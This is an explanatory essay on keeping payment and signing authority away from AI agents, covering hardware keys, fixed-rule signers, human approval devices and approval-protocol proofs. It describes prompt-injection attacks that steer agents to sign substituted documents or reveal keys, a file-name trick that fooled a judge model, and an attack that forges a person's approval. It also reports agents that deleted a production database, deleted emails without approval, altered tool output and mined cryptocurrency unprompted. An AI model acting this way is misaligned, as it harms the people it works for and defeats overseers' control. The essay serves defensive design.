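# Keeping authorization outside the reach of the AI agent that requests it

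## Proposing an action and authorizing it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending money or changing files, rather than only producing text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, describes agents as usually consisting of at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools. Some of an agent's actions are hard to undo, such as paying the wrong account or deleting a database that has no backup. One answer is to let the agent request such actions but give the power to authorize them to a separate signer, which can be a locked device, a person, a group of people or a program that applies fixed rules.

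The idea is much older than AI. Accounting departments have long had one employee prepare a payment and another release it, so that one person's mistake or fraud is not enough to move the money.

A firm might have an agent handle its supplier invoices. The agent reads each emailed invoice, matches it to an order and prepares the payment. Under the firm's policy, the finance manager must approve any payment that is above $10,000 or goes to a supplier who is not on an approved list. Ordinary code can apply this policy because it depends only on facts such as the payee and the amount. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) implements a rule of almost the same form, with an approved list of merchants and a cap on each payment, as part of a scheme that compensates users when an agent breaks a promise its provider made.

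### From proposal to execution

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, divide the arrangement into three phases, which they call propose, decide and execute. For the invoice agent the phases look like this:

1. The agent proposes. It fills in a structured request with the supplier, the account number, the amount and the invoice number. It has no login at the bank and no signing key, so the request moves no money.
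2. The signer decides. The request stops at the approval gate until the signer has compared it with the policy, or with their own judgement, and has either signed or refused.
3. A payment service checks the decision and executes. It confirms that the signature is genuine and that it covers this supplier, this account and this amount, and only then instructs the bank.

The check in the last step matters because, if an approval meant only "the agent may pay", the agent could get it for one invoice and use it to pay another. In Hua and colleagues' system, an approval to send an email holds for one session, one action, one tool and one exact set of inputs, so changing the recipient or the message requires a new approval. Tying an approval to the exact action is called effect binding.

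In Bhattarai and Vu's version, the signer is a program. It computes a function σ that takes the type of action, its parameters and the context (who is asking, in which session, with which data) and returns either "allow" or "deny". No language model takes part in computing σ, so persuasive wording does not affect the decision. A finance manager can notice that an invoice looks odd, though one in a hurry may miss it. The program can detect an oddity only if someone has written a rule for it.

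### What a signature proves

The signer usually records its decision as a digital signature. Software produces the signature by combining the message with a signing key, which is a secret number. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. The scheme is meant to make it infeasible to produce a signature that passes this check without the secret key. If someone changes one digit of the amount after signing, the check fails.

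So a valid signature proves that someone or something used this key on exactly this message. It does not prove that the finance manager understood the request and consented to it, which is what a firm wants from the manager's signature. The check gives the same result whether the manager read the request, misread it, or left the device unlocked on a desk. *Using MCP with Web3* (Delaroche, 2025), a Google Cloud guide to agents that make blockchain payments, therefore overstates what a signature proves when it describes one as "confirmation that you understand and consent to the action".

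The largest example is the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. According to *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026), the exchange's legitimate signers approved the malicious transactions, while the underlying network's cryptography stayed intact. The signers had no independent way to verify what they were approving. That account doesn't involve an AI agent, but an agent's signer faces the same problem.

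### An agent with its own key

Delaroche contrasts two ways for an agent to make transactions. In one, the agent only drafts a transaction, and the user's own wallet displays it for signature. In the other, the agent holds the key to its own wallet, the user sends it an allowance, and the agent signs and spends as it likes until the allowance runs out. In most of the examples Delaroche had seen by the end of 2025, the agent held a key directly. An agent that buys data or services from other agents all day needs money it can spend without waiting for anybody, and the allowance is supposed to limit losses.

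In a February 2026 experiment, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to make a million. Strangers then created a coin in the agent's honour and sent it 5% of the supply. When a user of the social network X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent sent all its holdings of the new coin, about 52 million tokens.

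SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports the cause given in Pash's own retrospective. A crash had wiped the agent's working memory, including the record that it already owned a large stake. After the restart, the agent bought a small amount of the coin for the gift, looked up its balance, mistook the whole 52 million for the new purchase and sent all of it.

Estimates of its loss vary. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the organisation's register of AI incidents, gives $441,000, and Pash estimated about $450,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, gives roughly $250,000. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. The sale probably raised so little because there were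 too few buyers for so many tokens. The higher figures are based on the market price, at which that many tokens could not be sold.

By any of these figures, the agent sent over a hundred times what the stranger had asked for, and nothing checked the transfer before it went through. A check on the amount would have been enough to stop it. Hua and colleagues note that their payment rule could catch this transfer without anyone establishing what the agent intended. Their scheme applies the rule afterwards, to settle a claim, but a signer can apply it beforehand. The allowance was a poor limit because Pash had put in $50,000, but the agent gave away tokens that other people had added.

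### Three kinds of agent

Lobstar Wilde made an error. An arrangement that stops errors may still fail against an agent that someone else is steering, or one that skillfully pursues its own goal. Much disagreement about signers arises because people have different kinds of agent in mind.

Errors are the most familiar case. Hua and colleagues collect several, including one in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze. Another agent deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent lost that instruction when it condensed its conversation history to save space. The approval requirement existed only in the agent's own memory. If the mail system itself had refused to delete anything without her approval, the emails would have survived even after the agent lost the instruction.

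An attacker can steer an agent with a prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads in material such as a web page or an invoice and treats as an instruction. Bhattarai and Vu attribute this weakness to language models receiving the user's request and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text. Any label that marks a passage as trustworthy is also text, so an attacker can write it too. They conclude that no amount of training can guarantee that a model will separate commands from data. They only sketch their proof, and they say it does not mean that every deployed agent will be compromised or that training never helps. But a low failure rate offers little reassurance to a firm that pays invoices, because the people sending them can keep trying. Hua and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which an outsider's message led one chatbot to pass a transfer instruction to a second bot with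 direct access to a wallet, and about $150,000 left the wallet.

The remaining kind of agent acts against its user's wishes without an outsider's involvement. NIST lists this separately, as the risk that an uncompromised model may "pursue misaligned objectives". The clearest public example is hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) relayed a report from a research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, that its agent had started mining cryptocurrency although none of the researchers had prompted it to. According to Hua and colleagues, the agent diverted computing capacity to the mining and opened an outside network connection, and its task authorized neither. The agent did this competently, but it is less clear whether it was pursuing a goal, and its actions did not need a signer's approval.

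Each of these agents poses a different problem for a signer. An erring agent's bad requests are often obviously wrong, like a gift a thousand times too large, and a cap catches many of them. An attacker designs a steered agent's requests and may keep them just under the cap, asking for $9,900 when the cap is $10,000. A sufficiently skilled agent with its own goal could also learn which requests the signer approves and shape the next one accordingly.

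### How the arrangement fails

Even if the firm has set everything up as described, there are three ways money can still go where it should not.

The signer may be misinformed. The finance manager may see a familiar supplier's name and approve a transaction whose account number belongs to somebody else. Bybit's signers were similarly misinformed. The danger grows if the signer relies on the agent for the facts. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. Agents had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

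The signer may see the true details and sign anyway, because the agent or the supplier has offered a persuasive reason or because of approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Fixed rules are not subject to approval fatigue, but it can still affect the people who grant exceptions to them.

The effect may also happen without the signer. For example, the agent might find a company card number in an old email, or a browser where someone has left the bank's website open, and pay the invoice that way. The signer has made no mistake, but the system lacks complete mediation, which requires every route to the effect to pass through the approval gate. This is hard to ensure when an agent can run arbitrary commands on a computer, because it then has more routes than anyone is likely to list.

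### The confused deputy

A failure from the 1970s shows that a system can check permissions every time and still fail to protect a file. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, where Tymshare had given it permission to write. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that directory, found that it had, and let it overwrite the bills.

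Hardy points out that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody later granted the compiler the extra permission. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to express which it was using. That made it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that uses it for someone who has none. Tymshare tried to patch the rules, until the conditions for opening a file took fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that names one resource and carries the permission to use it. The user would then have had to hand over permission along with the name.

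The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. The firm gives it the authority to pay, and a supplier writes the text that names the account. Adding a signer doesn't solve the problem if the signer checks only that the request comes from the firm's own agent. It would then repeat the operating system's mistake and sign payments for whoever wrote the invoice. The signer should check whether the firm owes this sum to the holder of this account.

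### The reference monitor

The standard for such a check also dates from the 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how to share a computer among users when one of them might be malicious and able to run programs of their own. An agent that writes and runs code is much like that user. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that validates each attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It set three requirements:

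- The mechanism must always be invoked. If some program has to skip the check, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker can simply change its answers.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests to cover it completely. Without that, nobody can know whether it satisfies the other two.

Anderson tested Honeywell's GCOS III, a system in use at the time, against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

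For the invoice agent, the first requirement means that the bank must refuse any payment from the firm that the signer has not approved, including payments made through the bank's website or by card. The second means that the firm must keep the cap, the supplier list and the signer's code where the agent cannot edit them. A program that compares a payee and an amount with a list can meet the third, but a finance manager or a large language model acting as signer cannot, because neither can be tested exhaustively. However, the program will pass a false $9,000 invoice from an approved supplier, which an attentive manager might have stopped.

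Bhattarai and Vu build on Anderson's work to show that if the check is deterministic, involves no language model and covers every action, nothing the agent writes can cause an action that the check denies. Nearly all the difficulty is in meeting those conditions. They distinguish this guarantee from safety in general, because an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

Engineers have used four main designs. The first keeps the signing key inside a tamper-resistant device that signs only what a fixed policy allows. The second has a person read and sign each request on a separate device, whose screen the agent can neither write to nor imitate. The third, multisig, requires valid signatures from at least k of n keys, so that deceiving a single signer is not enough. The fourth, the capability approach, limits what the agent can do, for instance by giving it a token that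 can only pay one invoice. Sceptics doubt all four because they think a sufficiently capable agent will find a way to mislead the signer, win them over, or bypass them.

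## The case for a key in hardware and fixed rules

The argument for letting a machine sign by fixed rules is that the wording of a request can't change the result. If the cap is $10,000, the program refuses a $12,000 payment whether the agent calls it routine or an emergency, and no matter how many times the agent asks.

Bhattarai and Vu compare agents to early web applications, which pasted whatever a visitor typed into a database command. A visitor could type a command of their own, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treated the text as a command. This worked without the database having to recognize suspicious text. Bhattarai and Vu want the same separation for agents. They think better-behaved models will still need it, because a model that tries to be helpful may help the attacker.

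### The command-gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu state their guarantee as a theorem about what they call a command gate, which has four parts:

- A is a finite list of the types of action that exist. For the invoice agent it could hold just two, "pay an invoice" and "ask the manager".
- T sets the type that each detail must have. An amount must be a number, for example.
- P is the set of conditions that make up the policy, such as the cap and the list of approved suppliers.
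- σ is the function that checks a proposed action against P and returns "allow" or "deny".

If σ is deterministic and computed without a language model, and if every action must pass through it, then no sequence of outputs from the agent's model can cause an action that is outside A or for which σ returns "deny".

This follows almost immediately, because nothing runs unless σ has allowed it. But deterministic code can still contain mistakes, whether in σ or in the code around it. Bhattarai and Vu say that the program that reads the agent's requests is also security-critical, as are the adapters that turn an approved request into, for example, an instruction to the bank.

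Another weak point is the information that σ receives. Suppose the firm's policy exempts refunds from the cap and lets the agent label payments as refunds. The agent can then exempt any payment without persuading anyone. The label has to come from a source the agent cannot edit, such as the firm's order records.

The theorem also holds for a bad policy, which the gate will enforce as strictly as a good one. Bhattarai and Vu concede that good rules are hard to write, because no program can decide for every action whether it is safe. They recommend cautious rules, even though these sometimes block legitimate work. For future systems, they propose that the gate block no more than 5% of legitimate tasks and take a median of less than 50 milliseconds to decide.

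Some critics find a finite list of actions too restrictive. Bhattarai and Vu reply that the operator chooses the list and can extend it to any legitimate use, as long as it never includes unlimited free-form execution. Excluding that limits an agent that pays invoices only slightly, but it limits a coding agent much more, because coding agents are useful largely for running commands that nobody listed.

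The theorem also does not specify where the signing key is kept. An agent that can read the key can make valid signatures by itself, and the bank could not tell them from signatures that σ allowed.

### How a device keeps a key

Many AI agents' keys are easy to access. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes keys kept in plain files, in settings that any program on the computer can read, and in software vaults. A vault is better than a file, but it still copies the key into ordinary memory when the key is used, and a sufficiently privileged program can read it there. The paper cites an incident in early 2026 in which a single malicious email exposed private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes.

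A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that generates a key internally and never releases it. A program logs in, usually with a PIN, to open a session. The device then gives the program a handle, a number that stands for the key. The program sends the handle and a message, and the device sends back a signature.

The handle is useless to a thief because it means nothing outside its session. The *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 2.40* (2014), from the standards body OASIS, covers the usual interface for such devices. It gives an example in which two programs refer to the same stored object by different numbers, 1 and 7, and neither can use the other's number. The owner can also mark a key as unextractable. The device will then not release the key even in encrypted form, and nobody can remove the mark.

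A trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip inside a computer, can keep a key in the same way, but it is slow. The chip that Sambrook and Sovio tested took about a third of a second to produce one signature.

An enclave is a protected area of a processor, designed so that the rest of the computer cannot read or change its contents. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives each of its enclaves separate memory and its own operating-system kernel, but no outside network, no permanent storage and no way to log in, even for an administrator. Data can enter and leave only through one local channel to the host computer.

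Because the enclave stores nothing permanently, it has to fetch its signing key each time it starts:

1. The enclave sends a key service an attestation, which is signed evidence of what code it is running. The attestation includes measurements of the code and a public key that belongs to the enclave.
2. The key service compares the measurements with those in its own policy. AWS publishes a policy of this kind, under which the service refuses any enclave whose measurements differ.
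3. If they match, the service decrypts the stored signing key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key. As AWS explains, only the private key inside the enclave can open the reply.

A key service's policy can release the key to only one version of an enclave's program, according to *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) by the security consultancy Trail of Bits. This makes an enclave attractive for signing by rule, because the payment rules can run beside the key. If someone changes the cap in the enclave's code from $10,000 to $100,000, the measurements change and the program no longer gets the key. This protection assumes that the agent cannot edit the key service's policy and that nobody physically attacks the processor.

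### Signatures that nobody approved

Keeping a key inside a device does not control what the device signs. OASIS acknowledges that after a user logs in, the interface does not limit which of the device's operations the user may perform. Its guide also warns that a rogue program on the same computer may alter the commands on their way to the device.

In 2011, an intruder obtained hundreds of signatures from the hardware security modules (HSMs) that held the signing keys of DigiNotar, a Dutch company. DigiNotar issued website certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular website, and browsers around the world trusted its signature. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the official investigation for the Dutch interior ministry, describes how the keys were protected. The HSMs were in a room that staff could enter only by passing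 through a set of interlocking doors, then using a hand scan and a PIN. Two people had to approve each ordinary request for a certificate. An authorized employee also had to insert a smartcard and enter another PIN before an HSM would use a key.

But the two people gave their approval in DigiNotar's office software. The servers connected to the HSM signed requests automatically, and neither the servers nor the HSM required proof that anyone had approved a request. Some keys were also always active, because the servers used them to sign routine lists of revoked certificates. The investigators inferred this from the lists, since DigiNotar could not produce a record of when its staff had activated keys.

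The intruder gained full control of these servers, so did not need to take the keys out of the HSM. The investigators identified 531 fraudulent certificates and warned that there could be more, because the intruder had tampered with records on the same machines. An attacker used one of the certificates, for Google's websites, to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month of the public discovery.

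The intruder also broke into DigiNotar's server for certificates used in shops' electronic payments, but that server's keys were probably not misused. DigiNotar reported that the smartcard for them had been in a vault throughout, and they were the only keys that the investigators could rule out as a source of fraudulent certificates. A key can't be misused while it is inactive, but an agent that has to sign things during the day needs an active one.

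DigiNotar had a rule that could detect the fraud, an automated test that compared issued certificates with its administrative records. The test had been out of order, and when staff restored it nine days after the first fraudulent certificate was issued, it detected the mismatch immediately. If the HSM had required a matching record before each signature, the intruder would have had to falsify the records as well. DigiNotar's approvals lacked effect binding, because nothing tied a signature to the request that two people had approved.

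Something similar happened to the software company Adobe a year later. *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) quotes the company's statement that attackers took over a server used for building software and requested signatures for malicious programs "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software". The key stayed in the HSM. The server could only request signatures from the signing system, but the attackers needed no other access. Adobe later revoked the certificate for all code signed after 10 July 2012 and reissued the affected products under a new one.

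An agent with an open session is in the same position as Adobe's server. Sambrook and Sovio call it a confused deputy, because the HSM cannot check whether a request reflects what the user wanted or what a stranger wrote in an email.

### Checks in front of the device

The proposed remedy is to treat the agent as untrustworthy and put four layers of checks between it and the device, which is the fifth layer.

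1. **Registration.** The operator registers the agent and the key store before any work begins, along with the kinds of request that the agent may ever make. An unregistered program cannot open a session.
2. **Session.** For each turn of the conversation, the system opens a new session that soon expires. It records the user's exact words before the agent reads any outside material, and the agent cannot alter that record.
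3. **Fixed checks.** Ordinary code checks that the request is of a permitted kind and that the session has not used up its quota of signatures. It also compares the document with a hash, if the operator has supplied one. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice two different documents never have the same one. Finally, the code checks whether the session involves material from outside, such as a web page.
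4. **Judge and person.** A second language model compares the user's words with the request and answers "approve", "block" or "unsure". "Block" ends the matter. The system passes the request to a person if the judge is unsure, if outside material is involved, or if the operator supplied no hash. If the person doesn't answer in time, the system refuses.
5. **Device.** The HSM, TPM or smartcard signs, and returns only the signature.

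The agent cannot use the tool for supplying a hash. If it could, an attacker could have the agent replace the hash and then submit a document that matches the new one.

Sambrook and Sovio also limited what the judge sees. It receives facts such as the file's name and size, but not its contents or any explanation from the agent, so that an attacker cannot write the judge a persuasive message. But the agent chooses which file to submit, and the file's name turned out to matter a good deal.

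### What the trials measured

In the main experiment, Sambrook and Sovio told three language models to follow every instruction they encountered. Each model attempted three signing tasks with each of four malicious instructions, three to sign a different document and one to reveal the signing key. Running each combination four times made 144 trials. The attacks succeeded in 18.1% of them when the checks were off and in none when the full system was on, with the right hash supplied in advance.

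The 18.1% combines two baselines. In the trials about signing the wrong document, the key was in the key store in both conditions, and only the checks differed. The attacks still succeeded in 18 of the 108 baseline trials, which is direct evidence that a protected key alone does not prevent misuse. In the trials about revealing the key, the baseline system kept the key in an ordinary file, and the agents gave it away in 8 of 36 trials. The full system had no such file to read.

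These rates show that the attacks can work, but not how common they would be in practice. Models instructed to obey everything are unusually easy targets. Sambrook and Sovio also left out a fourth model because only 1 of 48 attacks worked on it.

Zero successes in 144 trials is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%, at 95% confidence. That bound assumes each trial's outcome is random, which suits a language model better than a hash comparison. Code that compares two hashes correctly will refuse a substituted document every time. But the code may have a fault that these attacks did not trigger, or there may be a way around it. Sambrook and Sovio ran the attacks on a software imitation of an HSM. Their code passed its functional tests on a real TPM, but they did not repeat the attacks there.

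Further trials tested the judge and the referral to a person separately. In these trials, the malicious instruction was in the description of one of the agent's tools. The table shows how many attacks succeeded with and without each protection.

| Attack | Protection | Successes without it | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | Hash supplied in advance | 18 of 108 | 0 of 108 |
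| Reveal the signing key | Key in the key store | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Sign a document with an unrelated name | Judge alone | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sign a document with a plausible name | Judge alone | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Redirect an open-ended task | Referral to a person | 56 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The judge seemed very effective until Sambrook and Sovio adapted the attack to it. When the substitute document had a name resembling the expected one, the judge blocked none of the 60 attempts. The few attacks that failed did so for other reasons, at about the same rate as without the judge. This is the paper's strongest evidence for signing by rule, because a hash comparison does not depend on how plausible a file's name is. Sambrook and Sovio keep the judge only because it stops crude attacks before they reach a person, and they say every guarantee would hold without it.

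The result for requests referred to a person needs more caution, because no person took part. In the tests of legitimate work, the testing program approved these requests automatically. In the other tests, they went unanswered until time ran out, and the system counted the silence as a refusal. The experiment therefore shows that the system stops and asks, but not how often a real person would give the right answer.

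The checks did little harm to legitimate work. The models completed all 20 of the harmless tasks that they attempted, with or without the checks, although 20 is a small number. Delays were a bigger problem:

- With the TPM, a signature took about 0.35 seconds without the judge and 1.4 seconds with it.
- When 20 agents shared the TPM, a signature took 31 seconds on average even without the judge, and 67 of 100 requests failed, all because the chip was so slow that sessions expired or ran out of quota.
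- The judge could handle fewer than one request per second, however many agents were waiting.

Sambrook and Sovio therefore recommend the design for infrequent, valuable signatures. A firm that pays a hundred invoices a day would hardly notice a delay of a second or two on each.

### Fixing a payment before the agent reads its mail

Supplying the hash in advance is a form of pre-commitment, which means fixing the exact permitted action before the agent reads anything that could steer it. Sambrook and Sovio tested this only on documents, but they suggest it could also protect a payment if the operator fixes the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice.

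Suppose the firm orders forty chairs from an approved supplier for $6,400. Its purchasing system, which the agent cannot edit, takes the supplier's account number from the signed contract, combines it with the amount and the order number in a set format, and sends a hash of the result to the signer. The agent opens the mailbox only after the hash has been sent.

The mailbox contains the supplier's invoice and a forged message saying that the supplier has changed banks. Even if the agent believes the forgery and proposes to pay $6,400 into the new account, the signer computes the hash of the proposed payment, finds that it differs from the stored one and rejects the payment. A $10,000 cap would limit the size of each payment but still allow an attacker to collect $9,900 with an invented invoice. The signer rejects that payment too, because it accepts only the payment that matches the stored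 hash.

Because the hash must match exactly, a person has to look at the invoice even when a change is legitimate, such as when the supplier adds $85 for delivery or has changed banks. The method also can't detect false information in the original order. If the firm copied the account number from a fraudulent email when it placed the order, the signer will sign a payment to the fraudster.

A firm with many open orders would have to adapt Sambrook and Sovio's system, which keeps only one hash per session and replaces it with each new one. They decided against storing a batch because an attacker might then substitute one approved document for another. Such a swap matters less for payments, since the firm owes all of the sums anyway. But the signer would have to mark each order as paid, or the agent could pay for it twice.

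### Tasks with nothing to fix in advance

Sambrook and Sovio illustrate the limit of the method with a coding agent that signs its changes to a program. If the user has reviewed the exact change and only wants the agent to apply it, the user can supply its hash beforehand. But if the user asks the agent to find and fix a fault, the change doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing to hash. The same is true of an instruction such as "process my inbox and sign anything that needs signing".

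The firm knows the price of the chairs when it orders them, but it may not know what an emergency plumber will charge until the bill arrives. It could still fix part of the payment in advance, for example by allowing up to $2,000 to the plumber's usual account. This would stop an attacker from redirecting the money, though the plumber could still overcharge by hundreds of dollars without breaking the rule. If the firm has never used this plumber, it cannot fix the account in advance either.

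When the operator has supplied no hash, Sambrook and Sovio's system sends every request that the judge hasn't blocked to a person. They compare this with the simplest alternative, a key in hardware and a person who approves everything. For open-ended tasks the two arrangements are nearly the same, and most of the remaining difference disappears if an attacker gets past the judge. Their prototype sets no limit on how many requests reach the person, and they list the resulting fatigue as an unsolved problem. The added layers help almost only with work that someone can specify beforehand, because rules can then check the requests and no person has to approve them. An agent that a firm uses to handle whatever arrives will often need a human signer.

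## The case for a person who signs on a separate device

A finance manager can judge an emergency plumber's bill that no rule anticipated, but the manager's answer still has to reach the bank. If the manager reads the request and clicks "approve" on the computer that runs the agent, an agent that has taken over that computer can change what the manager reads or click the button itself. Supporters of separate signing devices therefore want the manager to read and approve important requests on hardware the agent cannot operate. Even an agent that controlled the whole computer could not then approve its own payment.

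### The untrusted terminal

Security researchers studied this problem long before there were AI agents. *Authentication and Delegation with Smart-Cards* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) considers people who log in on a machine they have little reason to trust, such as a public terminal in a hotel. Typing a password there lets the machine impersonate them later. The paper's ideal solution was a smart card with its own keyboard, display and clock, and enough computing power for public-key cryptography. The user would type a PIN on the card, where the terminal could not see it. The card would then sign a certificate that let the terminal act for the user for a limited time, such as an hour. Nobody sold such a card at the time, so the paper also describes what would be lost with cheaper cards. For instance, a card without a clock cannot check by itself whether a certificate has expired.

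The smart cards people used had no screen, so users couldn't see what the card was signing. Balfanz and Felten (1999), in *Hand-Held Computers Can Be Better Smart Cards*, pointed out that a malicious email program could show the user a friendly note addressed to the US president while the card signed a confession to a murder plot. They programmed a PalmPilot, a pocket computer with a touchscreen, to do the card's job. Users typed their PIN directly into it, so the email program never learned the PIN.

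But their prototype could not have stopped the false confession. The email program sent the PalmPilot only a hash of the message, so the PalmPilot could not display the message itself. Balfanz and Felten acknowledged this and proposed splitting future applications between a small trusted device and a large untrusted one. In a purchase, the PC would display the shop's goods, and the handheld would show the price and pay only after the user confirmed there.

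Weigold, Kramp and colleagues (2008) built something similar for online banking, the Zurich Trusted Information Channel. It was a USB stick with a small display and two buttons, OK and Cancel. Baentsch, Buhler and colleagues, from the same team at IBM, explain that the encrypted connection to the bank ended in the stick, and the PC only relayed it. When a customer ordered a transfer in the browser, the stick showed the important details and sent the order only after the customer pressed OK. If malware on the PC had replaced the account number, the customer would see the new number on the stick and could cancel.

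### Hardware wallets for agents

A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency and signs transactions that the owner confirms on it. In 2026 the manufacturer Ledger promoted its wallets as a way to control AI agents, with the slogan "agents propose, humans sign, and hardware enforces". In *Agent Payments with Ledger*, a hackathon project by the Ledger executive Ian Rogers and others, an agent drafts a payment, and a person reviews it on a web page, then checks and signs it on the wallet. The project was not an official product, but Ledger released its own toolkit in July. According to SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026), agents using the toolkit can read balances and draft transactions by themselves, but sensitive actions need confirmation on the wallet.

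Ledger claims that malicious software cannot alter what the secure screen on its device shows, and that pressing the button proves that a human with the device reviewed and authorized the action. The company also argues that a required confirmation would have exposed the 2026 attack in which one chatbot passed an outsider's transfer instruction to a second bot with a wallet. This is plausible, because the screen would have shown a large transfer to a stranger. But pressing a button, like any other way of signing, does not prove that the person understood the request. A bank that receives a signature also needs a way to know that it came from such a device and not from a program that the agent wrote.

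### What an approval protocol has to achieve

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, prove which properties a device needs for this kind of approval to work. The name stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning that the agent cannot remove the person from the decision. Their model has up to four parties:

- **H** is the person, who receives requests and answers yes or no.
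- **The agent's machine** is entirely under the adversary's control.
- **S** is the service that carries out the action, such as the bank. It is honest and does exactly what the person approved.
- **D** is a trusted device. It is optional, and also honest.

The person and the service cannot communicate directly. Their messages go through the agent's machine or, if there is one, the device. Each channel has a label that defines what the adversary can do there:

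| Label | Can the adversary read messages? | Can the adversary insert messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure (ins) | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic (auth) | Yes | No |
| Confidential (conf) | No | Yes |
| Secure (sec) | No | No |

The adversary can also delay or discard messages on any channel, so an agent can always prevent an approval from arriving. The aim is only to stop the agent from forging one.

A protocol consists of three procedures. *Enroll* gives the service a verification key, vk. *Approve(m)* presents a message m, such as "pay $6,400 to this account", to the person for approval and, if it succeeds, gives the service a proof π. *Verify(vk, m, π)* returns 1 if the proof is valid for that message and 0 if it is not.

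The protocol must have two properties:

- **Completeness.** If everyone follows the protocol, the adversary does not interfere and the person says yes to m, then the service obtains a vk and a π for which Verify(vk, m, π) = 1.
- **Approval-binding.** Whatever the adversary does, if it can produce a message m\* and a proof π\* for which Verify(vk, m\*, π\*) = 1, then the person was shown a request for m\* and said yes to it.

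A bank that refused every payment would satisfy approval-binding, so completeness is needed to rule out useless protocols. Approval-binding has to hold even if the adversary chooses how the person answers each request, so it does not depend on the person's good judgement, but it also does not protect anyone from a bad answer.

### Why the agent's machine cannot carry the approval alone

Without a trusted device, no protocol can have both properties. Breckenridge and colleagues prove this by describing an attack that works on every complete protocol:

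1. The agent's machine runs a simulated manager, a program that does whatever the protocol tells the real manager to do.
2. During enrollment, the machine delivers every message meant for the manager to the simulation instead, and treats the simulation's replies as the manager's.
3. The agent requests a payment of $9,900 to an attacker's account. The machine passes the bank's request to the simulation and makes it answer yes.
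4. The bank receives exactly the messages it would have received from a real manager who agreed. Because the protocol is complete, the bank must accept them.
5. The real manager never saw the request, so the protocol is not approval-binding.

Better cryptography would not help. The proof works even if the manager could encrypt and sign messages mentally, because the simulation could do the same. The proof depends on the manager starting with no secret that the machine lacks.

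The manager could agree a password with the bank in advance, but would have to type it into the agent's machine, and the agent could then reuse it. A list of one-time codes is better. In *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015) describe an election in which each voter receives a private sheet with a different random code for each candidate. The voter types one code into an untrusted computer, which cannot match it to a candidate and does not have the other candidates' codes. Basin et al. count the sheet as a trusted device, even though it is only paper. The sheet works because the candidates are known beforehand, but no sheet could list every payment a firm might need to make.

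Breckenridge and colleagues adopted both their way of modelling channels and their impossibility argument from Basin and colleagues.

### The two conditions

The 2015 paper also showed which connections to a trusted device make secure communication possible. In one of its protocols, the device needs a display but no buttons. The person types a message into the computer, which forwards it to the device. The device shows the message and a code computed from the message and a key it shares with the server. If the message is right, the person copies the code into the computer. The computer cannot then change the message, because it cannot compute the code for a different one.

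Basin and colleagues assumed that the device's own links to the person and the server were fully secure, and they let the device and the server share keys from the start. Breckenridge and colleagues drop both assumptions. They label each channel separately and start with no shared keys, so the service must first learn which key belongs to the device. If ℓ(D→H) is the label of the channel from the device to the person, and so on, a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

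1. **Between the person and the device:** ℓ(D→H) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(H→D) ∈ {auth, sec}. Either the device can show the person something that the adversary cannot read, or the person can send the device something that the adversary cannot forge.
2. **Between the device and the service:** ℓ(S→D) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(D→S) ∈ {auth, sec}. Either the service can send the device something that the adversary cannot read, or the device can send the service something that the adversary cannot forge.

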